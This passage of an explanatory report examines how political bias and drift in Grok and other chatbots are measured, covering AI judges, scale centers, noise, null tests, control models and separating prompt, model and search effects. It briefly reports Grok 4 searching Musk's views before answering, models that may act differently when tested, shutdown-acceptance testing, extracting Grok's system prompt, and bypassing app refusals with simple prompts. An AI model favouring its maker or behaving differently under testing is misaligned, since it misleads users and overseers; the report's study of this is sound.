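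Grok did not agree with every statement. For example, it opposed government ownership of public utilities and rejected the claim that renewable-energy subsidies distort the market. A tester would need to pair each statement with its opposite to find out how much a habit of agreeing contributed to the results.

Promptfoo claims that Grok is harsher on Musk's companies than any other model. It bases this on Grok's average score of 0.514 on statements about Musk and his companies, which is 0.141 below Grok's overall average. Promptfoo calls this gap "14.1% MORE CRITICAL" and suggests that xAI overcorrected in response to accusations of favoritism.

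But the scale runs from right to left, not from favorable to critical, so the lower score means only that Grok's answers on these subjects were further to the right than its other answers. A friendlier attitude could easily explain that. For example, if a statement called for stricter regulation of Tesla, a reply defending the company would probably count as right-wing and lower the average. The drop is credible because all four models that Promptfoo used as judges found a similar one, but it doesn't measure how harsh Grok's answers were.

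Tests that come closer to measuring favoritism suggest the opposite. Finke and Casper found that xAI's models were the most partial to their own maker. The Decoder describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI in which almost every model named Mahatma Gandhi as its favorite person, while the latest Grok models always named Musk. Neither result settles how Grok 4 treated Musk's companies in July 2025, but Promptfoo published all the replies, so a judge could rescore them for favorability.

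### Word limits and added instructions

The Post sent its questions through the API with instructions to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The researchers who wrote the questions had used the same instructions but asked for longer replies. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

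A critic of the Post's article later reran the test on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, first with the original instructions and then with progressively fewer. The last run also dropped questions the critic considered fringe. The table shows the share of answers that presented only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
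| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

Just removing the instructions eliminated about three-quarters of Claude's one-sided answers, although none of them mentioned politics. When the critic removed individual sentences instead, the one about the essay's title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

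The rerun did not include Grok. Without the word limit, Grok might have given fewer left-only answers, but it might also have given fewer right-only answers, and the Claude results don't show which would have fallen more. The Post's finding about Grok therefore applies to 30-word answers.

A model may receive instructions even when a tester adds no system prompt. Convovo added none, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers couldn't read or remove. If that hidden text changes between two tests, Grok's answers may change too.

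### The choice of questions

Grok 4 strongly agreed with Promptfoo's statement that the national minimum wage should be $15 an hour. In PoliticsBench, Grok 4.1 opposed raising it to $25. These answers are compatible, but they would look like a move to the right if both were recorded only as views on the minimum wage. Two versions of Claude also differed this way, with one supporting the $15 wage in Promptfoo's test and the other opposing the $25 wage in PoliticsBench.

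On some questions, almost any chatbot gives a left-leaning answer. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. Every other model's answer therefore counted as one-sided, although most Republicans would probably also say no. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. About 11 of the 30 questions failed this standard, judging by the number of replies that remained.

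Voting advice is also different because choosing a candidate involves more than policy. In Convovo's main test, Grok received only the name of the race and searched the web for the candidates, so its choice could depend on which pages it found. A chatbot might support a wealth tax but still recommend Republicans because it gave more weight to experience, or to its sources' coverage of a scandal. Two quizzes that Brookings gave the same version of Grok show that even tests of general political opinion can produce quite different labels.

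### AI judges

It is unclear which model judged the answers for Promptfoo's main scores. The judge is GPT-4o in the text, GPT-4.1 in the section on limitations, and GPT-5 in the sample configuration. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so Promptfoo probably updated the configuration after the test.

In a second experiment, Promptfoo had all four tested models judge every reply. Grok's average was 0.628 with Claude as the judge, 0.647 with Gemini, 0.659 with Grok itself and 0.685 with GPT-4.1. All four put Grok on the left, so the uncertainty about the original judge does not affect that conclusion. In a comparison over time, however, a tester who used GPT-4.1 one year and Claude the next would measure a shift of 0.057 to the right, even if every reply was identical.

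The judges' ratings were closely correlated, at 0.92 or above, but two judges can rank replies in nearly the same order while one rates all of them further to the left.

Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main judge and found that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of pairs. Their overall results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply only said that the issue was complex, whereas Claude required comparable substance on both sides. In a similar exercise with human judges, Anthropic found that people agreed on only 85 percent of pairs.

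The scoring rule can matter more than the judge. After the critic of the Post's test removed the fringe questions, only 15.8 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the rest gave exclusively left-leaning arguments. When AI judges instead checked the same answers for any preference for the left, including in answers that discussed both sides, they found one in 72.6 percent.

### Where the center lies

PoliticsBench gives three different overall scores for Grok 4.1, all negative, which means right-leaning on its scale. The text first gives −22.7, without showing how Khetan and Khetan calculated it, and then gives a mean of −7.81. A table of results by trait gives −17.84.

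The best figure is −7.81, the average over the 20 scenarios and the only one with a measure of uncertainty. Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.83. That spread reproduces the reported p-value of 0.27 and gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −22 to +7, so the test does not establish that Grok is right of center on this scale. The figure of −17.84 can be calculated exactly from the ten trait scores and their weights, but it probably covers a different set of replies, because other models' scores also differ between the two tables. Llama's, for example, is 38.64 in one and 22.33 in the other.

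The scale's zero is doubtful. To check their three AI judges, Khetan and Khetan gave them a deliberately balanced reply. The judges' scores largely agreed, but the reply averaged +15.5, which is left of zero. If +15.5 were the center, Grok would be 23 points right of center, more than three times its standard error, and the seven other models would be 9 to 23 points left. One balanced reply is weak evidence for moving the center, but whether Grok's lean is statistically significant depends on which center is used.

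PoliticsBench also treats a confident style as a political position, counting "moral certainty" as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one. A blunt socialist would therefore score further right too. Grok scored 17.87 out of 20 for moral certainty, which accounts for 7.87 of the 17.84 points that put it on the right in the trait table. Promptfoo's judge rated blunt answers as far left or far right according to their content, so bluntness alone could make Grok look more conservative in PoliticsBench than in Promptfoo's test.

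The other tests define neutrality differently. The Post treated answers that present both sides as the most balanced, so Gemini looked neutral even when it offered an argument for conquest. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom the Post interviewed, said that neutrality is "only one of the values" people care about. Convovo's test has no obvious neutral point. A chatbot that always recommended the incumbent would favor whichever party held more of the seats, so an uneven split between the parties wouldn't necessarily show partisan bias.

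### Why the results do not form a trend

Converting the results to a common scale would not solve these problems. On a scale from −100 to +100, Grok 4's Promptfoo score of 0.655 would become +31. Grok 4.1 scored −7.81 in PoliticsBench, so Grok would appear to have moved 39 points to the right. By the same calculation, OpenAI's model would appear to have moved 20 points to the right, Google's 15 and Anthropic's 4, although the Claude model in PoliticsBench was older than the one Promptfoo had tested. Subtracting the other companies' average change from Grok's would not isolate its real movement either, because PoliticsBench penalizes Grok's certainty more heavily than theirs.

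Grok's voting advice appears to have reversed even more sharply. In November 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, reported that Grok had endorsed Democrats for governor, attorney general and other offices in Virginia, and no Republicans. PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, reported that Grok gave similar advice when shown sample ballots. Less than a year later, Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly chose Republicans.

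Some of that change may be real. But the earlier cases are individual exchanges that partisan outlets chose to publish, apparently from the consumer product, while Convovo's figure comes from the API. The closest match to the 2025 cases is Convovo's attempt with the Grok app, which refused to choose.

Grok's position relative to ChatGPT is more consistent than its scores. In all four tests that measured left and right, Grok was to the right of OpenAI's model. Rozado's quiz in December 2023 had put Grok slightly to the left of ChatGPT. The order may have reversed since then, but the quiz was a different test, and ChatGPT could have moved too.

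Measuring drift requires using the same questions, instructions, interface, refusal rule, and judge both times. Anthropic, for example, reported in October 2026 that its newer Claude models scored 99 percent for even-handedness, up from about 95 percent a year earlier. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs or the judge in the pages it consulted for its editorial *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Without those details, an outsider cannot tell how much of the increase came from the models.

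Promptfoo's test could still serve as a baseline for measuring how Grok changed. A tester could send the same 2,500 statements to a current version of Grok, with the same instructions, and have one judge score the old and new replies together. The original run took 20 minutes and cost about $280 for all four models. If the statements lean to one side, they would distort both averages but have less effect on the difference between them.

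## How large a difference must be before it counts as drift

A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about it has changed, so Grok's scores before and after an update will differ somewhat even if a tester asks the same questions in the same way. A difference is evidence of drift only if it is larger than this variation. If other chatbots' answers shifted in the same direction over the same months, xAI's decisions may not be the reason Grok's did.

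### Sources of noise

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers a minute apart. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even setting it to zero does not remove all of it. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They ran the models without internet access at zero temperature, but the replies still fluctuated from day to day, and the researchers could not find the cause.

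Question order adds noise when a tester puts several questions in one conversation. Brookings avoided this by opening a new chat for every question.

Rewording the prompts on a single question can change the stance a test measures. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Grok 4.3 leaned further toward treating climate change as urgent when neutral prompts came from a fixed template than when a language model wrote them. The gap was more than a point on the study's stance scale for two of the three kinds of request, but only 0.27 for the third. On Israel and Palestine, the gap disappeared. Because the effect varies by topic and kind of request, a tester can't correct for a change of wording by subtracting the same amount from every score.

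An AI judge may also score the same reply differently the second time, though this seems a minor problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had a judge label 600 replies twice, and 98.5 percent of the labels matched. The judge accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the study's comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models being tested. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than finding a better judge.

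### The null test

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, designed the test to detect changes in traits such as a model's willingness to accept being shut down. It does not cover political opinions, but the same steps work for any question with scored answers. The two main question sets have 30 questions each, and Kaplan used six paraphrases of every question. Each version of a model answers all the paraphrases twice. A null test compares these two sets of answers, and because the model is the same both times, any difference is noise.

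On questions about self-interest, Kaplan ran this comparison for 40 combinations of model and settings. The share of desirable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets. The statistical test wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, matching its intended 5 percent error rate.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On one arithmetic task, 67.6 percent of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions. According to Kaplan, the researchers also asked the same version again and found that its answers differed at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. If the noise on the arithmetic task was anywhere near those rates, it can't explain the change.

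A change well above the noise can still be misleading. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent on a test in which half the numbers were prime. The June version classed almost every number as not prime, so its score mostly reflected a shift to giving the same answer each time.

A model's score on a political quiz can shift because it has become more likely to agree with any statement, even if its political opinions haven't changed. Törnberg and Schimmel classified the statements in the Political Compass Test and found 36 that lean right and 20 that lean left. Nearly all of the imbalance is on the social scale, where 25 lean right and 10 lean left, compared with 11 and 10 on the economic scale. If an update only made Grok agree with statements more often, its social score would move toward the authoritarian end and its economic score would hardly change.

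### The smallest detectable change

The amount of noise determines how small a change a test can detect. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as one that the test would catch 80 percent of the time. To count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, a measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because noise lowers the measurement as often as it raises it. Another 0.84 standard errors brings the chance up to 80 percent:

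smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desirable answer about 95 percent of the time. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Adding paraphrases of the existing questions helps less, because a model tends to answer them the same way.

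These results suggest roughly how large a shift the New York Times could detect with 41 questions. Kaplan collected 12 answers per question from each version, a plausible number for the Times as well. If Grok's political answers varied as much as those of Kaplan's noisier models, 41 questions could reliably reveal a shift of about 5.5 to 9 percentage points in how often Grok gave conservative answers. A 3-point shift would therefore be weak evidence of drift, while a 20-point shift would be very unlikely to come from noise alone.

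Much of this precision comes from asking the same questions both times. In PoliticsBench, Grok's scores varied much more between role-play scenarios than most other models' scores did. If Khetan and Khetan tested a later version of Grok on 20 new scenarios and its scores varied as widely, the two versions' average scores would have to differ by about 27 points on the 200-point scale to meet Kaplan's standard. Reusing the original scenarios would lower that threshold, because differences between the scenarios would affect both averages equally.

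An overall average can hide a large change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven traits. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Grok's answers in the Times test moved right on the economy and left on social issues, so a single average could also have hidden most of that movement.

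Switching reasoning on or off had an even larger effect. One of Kaplan's retrained models scored 1.2 points below its comparison model on self-interest when it reasoned before answering, but 30.4 points below with reasoning switched off. Comparing a Grok version that reasons with one that doesn't could therefore show a large difference caused by that setting. Kaplan tested two small open models and changed them deliberately, so these figures may not apply to a commercial model such as Grok. A tester could, however, follow the same procedure through the API.

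### Why a judge's bias mostly cancels

Suppose a judge scores every reply 0.5 points too low on a scale where higher numbers are further right. Both versions' averages will be 0.5 points too low, and subtracting one from the other removes the error:

(after − 0.5) − (before − 0.5) = after − before

Kaplan concludes that a judge can be imperfect, and even less capable than the model it scores, as long as its errors are the same for both versions. The company that makes the judge may update it between the two tests, which is another reason to score all the replies together.

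The bias cancels completely only if it is a fixed amount. When Kaplan tested the medical-advice judge on replies from an existing dataset, the judge identified only 77 percent of the harmful ones but made no mistakes on the correct ones. With that judge, a real rise of 40 points in harmful advice would appear as a rise of only about 31.

A judge's bias does not cancel between versions either if it depends on style. On PoliticsBench, for example, an update that only made Grok blunter would move its score to the right. Kaplan adds that no judge can make up for questions that don't cover the opinion that changed, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

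### A month of daily testing

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), independent researcher Oleg Vasilyev measured noise on a political task in ordinary chat windows. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. The study did not include Grok. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, and the order changed each day.

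| Ratings compared | Average difference per action |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points, but 0.55 for Mistral |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 points more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | A further 0.06 to 0.14 points, but more for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points, but 0.38 between the two Opus settings |

These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so they would be above zero even for a chatbot that never changed. A difference over time therefore has to be compared with the same-day figure rather than with zero.

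Vasilyev attributes the jump between consecutive days mostly to the new order of the list, because one more day of news could hardly change a chatbot's view of a law passed in 2010. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from that of the extra day. If Vasilyev is right, then for most of the chatbots, reshuffling the list had at least as much effect as the next 24 days did.

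The slow growth does not include everything that happened during the month. Vasilyev also found three changes in the services themselves:

- **Claude Sonnet 5:** On six days it gave August 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it gave twice as many scores of zero. A user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself.
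- **Mistral:** On 27 September the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of the service. The visible signs were a renamed privacy mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. The ratings became milder, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 for the rest of the month.
- **Claude Opus 5:** On five days between 15 and 21 September it gave noticeably more neutral ratings. At the higher effort setting, the share of zeros rose to 14 percent, from no more than 2.5 percent on other days. Nothing in the interface or in the model's description of itself had changed.

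The Opus episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev continued to use Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, so comparing prompts would not have revealed the episode. A tester who measured Opus 5 only on 21 and 22 September would have mistaken its return to normal for a new shift in its answers.

To confirm the Mistral change, Vasilyev randomly reassigned the 30 days to "before" and "after" groups a million times and checked how often the gap between the groups was as large as the real one. For seven of the eight measures, this happened less than once in 10,000 tries. This test requires measurements on many days, and none of the published comparisons of Grok's politics has them.

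### Sudden changes without an announced cause

Changes in how often a chatbot answers can also be brief. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a project that sends chatbots the same questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, but its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. A tester who compared only August with October would have missed the increase.

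In their 2024 election survey, Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt steps in models' answers. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, sometimes adding a line such as "I am a Democrat". They measured how far the meaning of each model's daily replies was from that model's average. Lasting steps appeared on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October step had a known explanation: OpenAI had replaced the version of GPT-4o behind the same name.

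The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini. It would be surprising for two companies to update their models on the same day, and the researchers were using fixed versions of two of the Claude models. Their Perplexity model also switched to a new version on that date, so perhaps an edit to their own software caused the step. The researchers do not consider this possibility, but it is a good reason for testers to record changes to the test as well.

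Cen and colleagues used a measure that detects changes in text but not whether answers moved left or right. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote both before and after 3 September, but afterward it began its refusals with an apology. That change lasted, but it didn't affect the political content of the replies.

New releases usually change results more than noise does. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model families on the same questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next, while noise alone would account for about 2.2. Nearly half of the moves were downward. Some difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4 is therefore likely, whatever xAI intended, and the direction of the change is more informative than the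 fact that a change occurred.

### Subtracting the change in other chatbots

A control model is another chatbot that answers the same questions at the same times as Grok. The tester subtracts the controls' average change from Grok's:

change particular to Grok = (Grok after − Grok before) − (others after − others before)

The table gives an example with invented scores, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

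| Chatbot (invented scores) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Control A | −4.5 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| Control B | −4.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Control C | −3.5 | −2.3 | +1.2 |
| Average of the controls | −4.0 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

Grok moved 2.0 points to the right and the controls moved 0.6, so Grok moved 1.4 points more than the controls. If each score has a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of that difference is about 0.49. By Kaplan's rule, the smallest detectable change is then just under 1.4 points, so this test is barely precise enough to detect the difference.

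The three controls also differ from one another, which matters for judging whether Grok's change was unusual. Given how much they vary, an ordinary fourth chatbot would differ from their average by 1.4 points or more about one time in six. More controls would give a better idea of what is normal.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affects all the chatbots equally, such as a major news event or an accidental change in the test. It assumes that Grok would otherwise have moved as much as the other chatbots did. That assumption could fail if the other chatbots don't search X, because a change in what people post there might affect only Grok. It could also fail if another company adjusted its chatbot's politics during the same months.

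Grok needs to be compared with other chatbots because their political answers also change over time. In *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The models stayed generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues also found that newer GPT versions appeared less left-leaning. A small rightward shift in Grok could therefore be part of a general trend.

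Nogueira and colleagues also found that the models hedged more over time. If the researchers scored hedged answers as neutral, as many do with refusals, the extra hedging alone would move a left-leaning model's average to the right.

Control questions can help show whether a model's answers changed because it lost knowledge in general. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested Grok and three other models on a pseudo-scientific claim before and after an unannounced update to Grok in November 2025. It also included one clearly valid scientific statement and one clearly invalid one. In every round, all four models rated the valid statement at 95 or above out of 100 and the invalid one at 5 or below, so a general loss of scientific knowledge could not explain differences on the pseudo-scientific claim. A political test could include factual questions for the same purpose, such as how many senators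 each state has.

### Noise and controls in the Grok comparisons

| Comparison | Repeated answers | Null test | Other chatbots tested both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Yes, number not reported | None reported | None reported |
| Answers that changed after Musk complained | Rarely | No | No |
| Brookings | Three per question | None reported | Yes |
| Timoneda | 50 conversations per user and model | No | No |
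| *Don't Change My View* | Yes | Yes | Not needed, since it compared prompts |

The Times needed control models less than the others did, because its reporters could question all the reconstructed versions at about the same time. But it would have been useful and easy to run a null test by sending the 16 May prompt twice and comparing the two sets of answers. If Grok splits evenly on a question, two sets of 20 answers under the same prompt will show different percentages about 87 percent of the time. Many questions would therefore appear to move even if nothing had changed, roughly half of them to the right, as the sign test assumes. The newspaper's count needs to be compared with that baseline.

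Brookings is the best controlled of the political comparisons. It did not run a null test, but Rozado's earlier measurements of run-to-run variation can partly replace one. Those measurements imply that the smallest detectable change on the Political Compass is about 0.8 points for a typical chatbot scoring around −4. That figure accounts for random variation between runs but not for the difference in wording between the two studies. The same limit applies to the finding that the other chatbots did not move to the right, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

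With 100 conversations per group and model, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* can detect changes in the answer rate of about 20 percentage points or more. The changes after the second press, 32 points for liberals and 25 for conservatives, both exceed that. But each of the five users has only one script, and running it 50 times does not show whether another liberal who phrased things differently would get the same treatment.

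*Don't Change My View* is the only one of these studies with a null test on Grok. None of the test's 13 trials raised a false alarm, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 percent.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) ran the same test on five Grok releases and on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which can serve as controls for Grok's changes over several updates. Grok's results went up and down without a steady trend. However, the test measures how evenly a model treats the left and the right, not which positions it takes, so Grok's opinions could have changed without affecting its score.

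## Separating the prompt from the model, the search results and the interface

If Grok's answers shifted by more than the noise and by more than other chatbots' answers did, something about Grok changed, but the size of the shift doesn't identify the cause. In the summer of 2025, xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times and released a new model, which sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Any of these could have changed a political answer.

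### Splitting a change into parts

Let Y(model, prompt) be Grok's average score on a set of political questions for a given model and system prompt. Two models and two prompts give four scores. The scores below are invented and use a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| Invented scores | May prompt | July prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | −4 | −3 |
| Grok 4 | −2 | +2 |

A user who had Grok 3 with the May prompt and later Grok 4 with the July prompt would see the score rise from −4 to +2, a total change of 6 points. That total has three parts:

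prompt effect = Y(Grok 3, July) − Y(Grok 3, May) = −3 − (−4) = 1

model effect = Y(Grok 4, May) − Y(Grok 3, May) = −2 − (−4) = 2

interaction = total − prompt effect − model effect = 6 − 1 − 2 = 3

The interaction is the extra change that appears only when the model and the prompt both change. Here the July prompt moves Grok 3 by 1 point and Grok 4 by 4 points, so the interaction is 3 points.

Because the prompt and the model interact, the prompt's share of the shift depends on which is changed first in the calculation. The prompt accounts for 1 of the 6 points if it is changed first, and 4 if the model is. Reporting all four scores is clearer than averaging the two results, which is only a convention for dividing up the interaction.

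The effect of Grok's prompt could plausibly depend a lot on which model receives it. *Don't Change My View* reproduces the Grok 4 prompt, where the line about media bias is part of an instruction for controversial questions that require a search. That line should have less effect on a model that rarely searches.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a simple difference. If each score has a standard error of 0.3, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.42, and the interaction, which uses four scores, has a standard error of 0.6. For a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting them, a prompt effect would have to be at least about 1.2 points and an interaction at least about 1.7.

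### The prompts and the new model in July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after it withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect and two days before it issued new instructions. A subscriber who asked Grok the same question on 8 July and 11 July, and switched to the new model in between, changed both the model and the prompt. To separate the two, a tester would also need answers from Grok 3 with the later prompt and Grok 4 with the earlier one.

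According to the prompt in *Don't Change My View*, only paying subscribers could use Grok 4, while Grok 3 was still free. If free users of the website and apps stayed on Grok 3 that week, the release of Grok 4 could not have changed their answers. Saved answers from both groups would have helped separate the causes, but none of the comparisons used them.

If the New York Times reporters used one model for all the old prompts, they isolated the effect of the prompt on that model. In the invented example, a tester who used Grok 4 would correctly find that the July prompt moved it by 4 points. But the tester's "May" version would score −2, whereas the Grok that people used in May scored −4.

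Search could widen the gap between a reconstructed version and the original. According to xAI's documentation from September 2026, a model has no access to current events through the API unless the developer turns on the search tools. If the same was true in 2025 and the reporters left search off, xAI's instructions about how to treat sources had little to apply to. The reconstruction might then have understated how much those instructions affected Grok's answers on X, where it could search.

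Brookings said that fine-tuning "most likely" caused the shift it found. Its comparison cannot support that, because the model, the prompt and the search tools could all have changed since the earlier test. Its example also fits a prompt edit better. Brookings attributes the overnight change in Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization to the release of a new version, but the documented change on 11 July was to the prompt.

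Training could still explain much of the longer shift, since David Rozado found Grok 3 closer to the center before any of the prompts that the Times tested. But the Times got more neutral answers from the business version, which had no editorial prompt, so by that summer the prompt probably mattered too. Training may have moved Grok toward the center before the prompts pushed some of its answers further right. To measure training's contribution, Brookings would have had to give the quiz to successive models under one fixed prompt.

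### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes checked Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard first documented this. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch then reproduced the behavior on several subjects. When it asked about US immigration policy, Grok's displayed reasoning included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports.

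In *Grok*, Willison (2025) published the full record of one such answer. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok reasoned that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched the web and Musk's posts on X, retrieved 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel". Another user put the same question to Grok 4, which searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The same question could therefore lead to different searches and opposite answers, though two replies are too few to show how often each answer occurred.

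The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The Brookings quiz asked for "your preferences", which is closer to the wording that set off the searches for Musk's views, but by then xAI had told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's beliefs.

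Neither the system prompt nor the search instructions that Willison got Grok to print mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. By 13 July, The Decoder reported, xAI had written in the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI was using the prompt to suppress a behavior that it traced to the model. The prompt and the model interact here, because an instruction to disregard Musk's beliefs matters only if the model would otherwise consult them.

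The behavior was limited to certain questions. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok did not cite Musk in most tests by the news agency AFP. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts, and wrote that his latest posts did not mention the race. It still added that the $30 minimum wage proposed by the Democrat Zohran Mamdani could conflict with Musk's vision.

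If Musk endorsed a candidate in the morning, Grok might give a different answer that afternoon, even with the same model and prompt. A tester would correctly record this as drift toward Musk, though no one at xAI had changed anything. To check for this, a tester could save the posts Grok retrieved the first time and supply them again later. If Grok then gives its old answer, the change came from the search results.

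### Convovo's runs without web search

Convovo's October 2026 test of voting advice is the clearest evidence that search affects Grok's political answers. With search on, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its two-party answers. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later repeated the test on 30 races with search off, giving the models the candidates' names. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of those races and picked the Democrat in the other three. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times.

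A larger run gave a similar result. Convovo asked both models about all 479 races three times, with search off and the candidates named. According to 林, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43.

Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is mostly fixed in its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports how often some of those sources appeared in Grok's answers: a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent, and X in 41 percent.

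The comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because the later runs also added the candidates' names to the question, while Convovo's main test named only the race. Convovo also tried the original question with search off, which would be the better comparison, but the news reports give only the results with names. Supplying the names probably wasn't the main reason for the refusals, since it makes choosing easier. However, the larger run also listed the candidates' parties, which may have made the request look more partisan.

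Without search, Grok usually refuses to choose, but that doesn't show it is neutral. The three Democratic picks are weak evidence about which way it would lean. If Grok still favored Republicans 92 percent of the time, three Democrats in a row would be very unlikely, but those three races may have been unusual. Parikh noticed that Grok tended to recommend the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal, and an old scandal could have been in the model's training data.

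The search results are also hard to separate from the model, because the model generates the search queries. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for their positions on health care and abortion. Сизов reports that Parikh suspects both models were searching for reasons to support preferences they already had. If so, Grok's existing leaning partly explains why it found the conservative sources, which then influenced its answers.

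A tester could help settle this by swapping the search results, giving Grok the pages GPT retrieved for each race and GPT the pages Grok retrieved. If Grok then recommended mostly Democrats, the pages would be determining its answers. If it still recommended Republicans, the preference would have to come from the model or its instructions.

Those instructions may include some that xAI has not published. The researchers could not read roughly 1,240 tokens, which Parikh thought were potentially "hidden instructions" and unlikely to come from the weights. They could also be ordinary descriptions of the search tools. A simple check would be to compare the token count with search on and off. If xAI was already adding text to API requests in 2025, the Times's version without a prompt may have received instructions too.

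### The app and the API

According to the *Introduction* to xAI's developer documentation, the same models power the API and the consumer services. If a tester asks both the same question at the same time and the answers differ by more than chance, the cause should be something xAI has added around the model. It could be the prompt or the search tools, but Metaxa and Engler also describe separate filters that can alter or refuse a user's request. An outsider who receives a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

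In Convovo's tests, the apps and the API differed mainly in whether they answered. Сизов reports that Parikh got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the API's.

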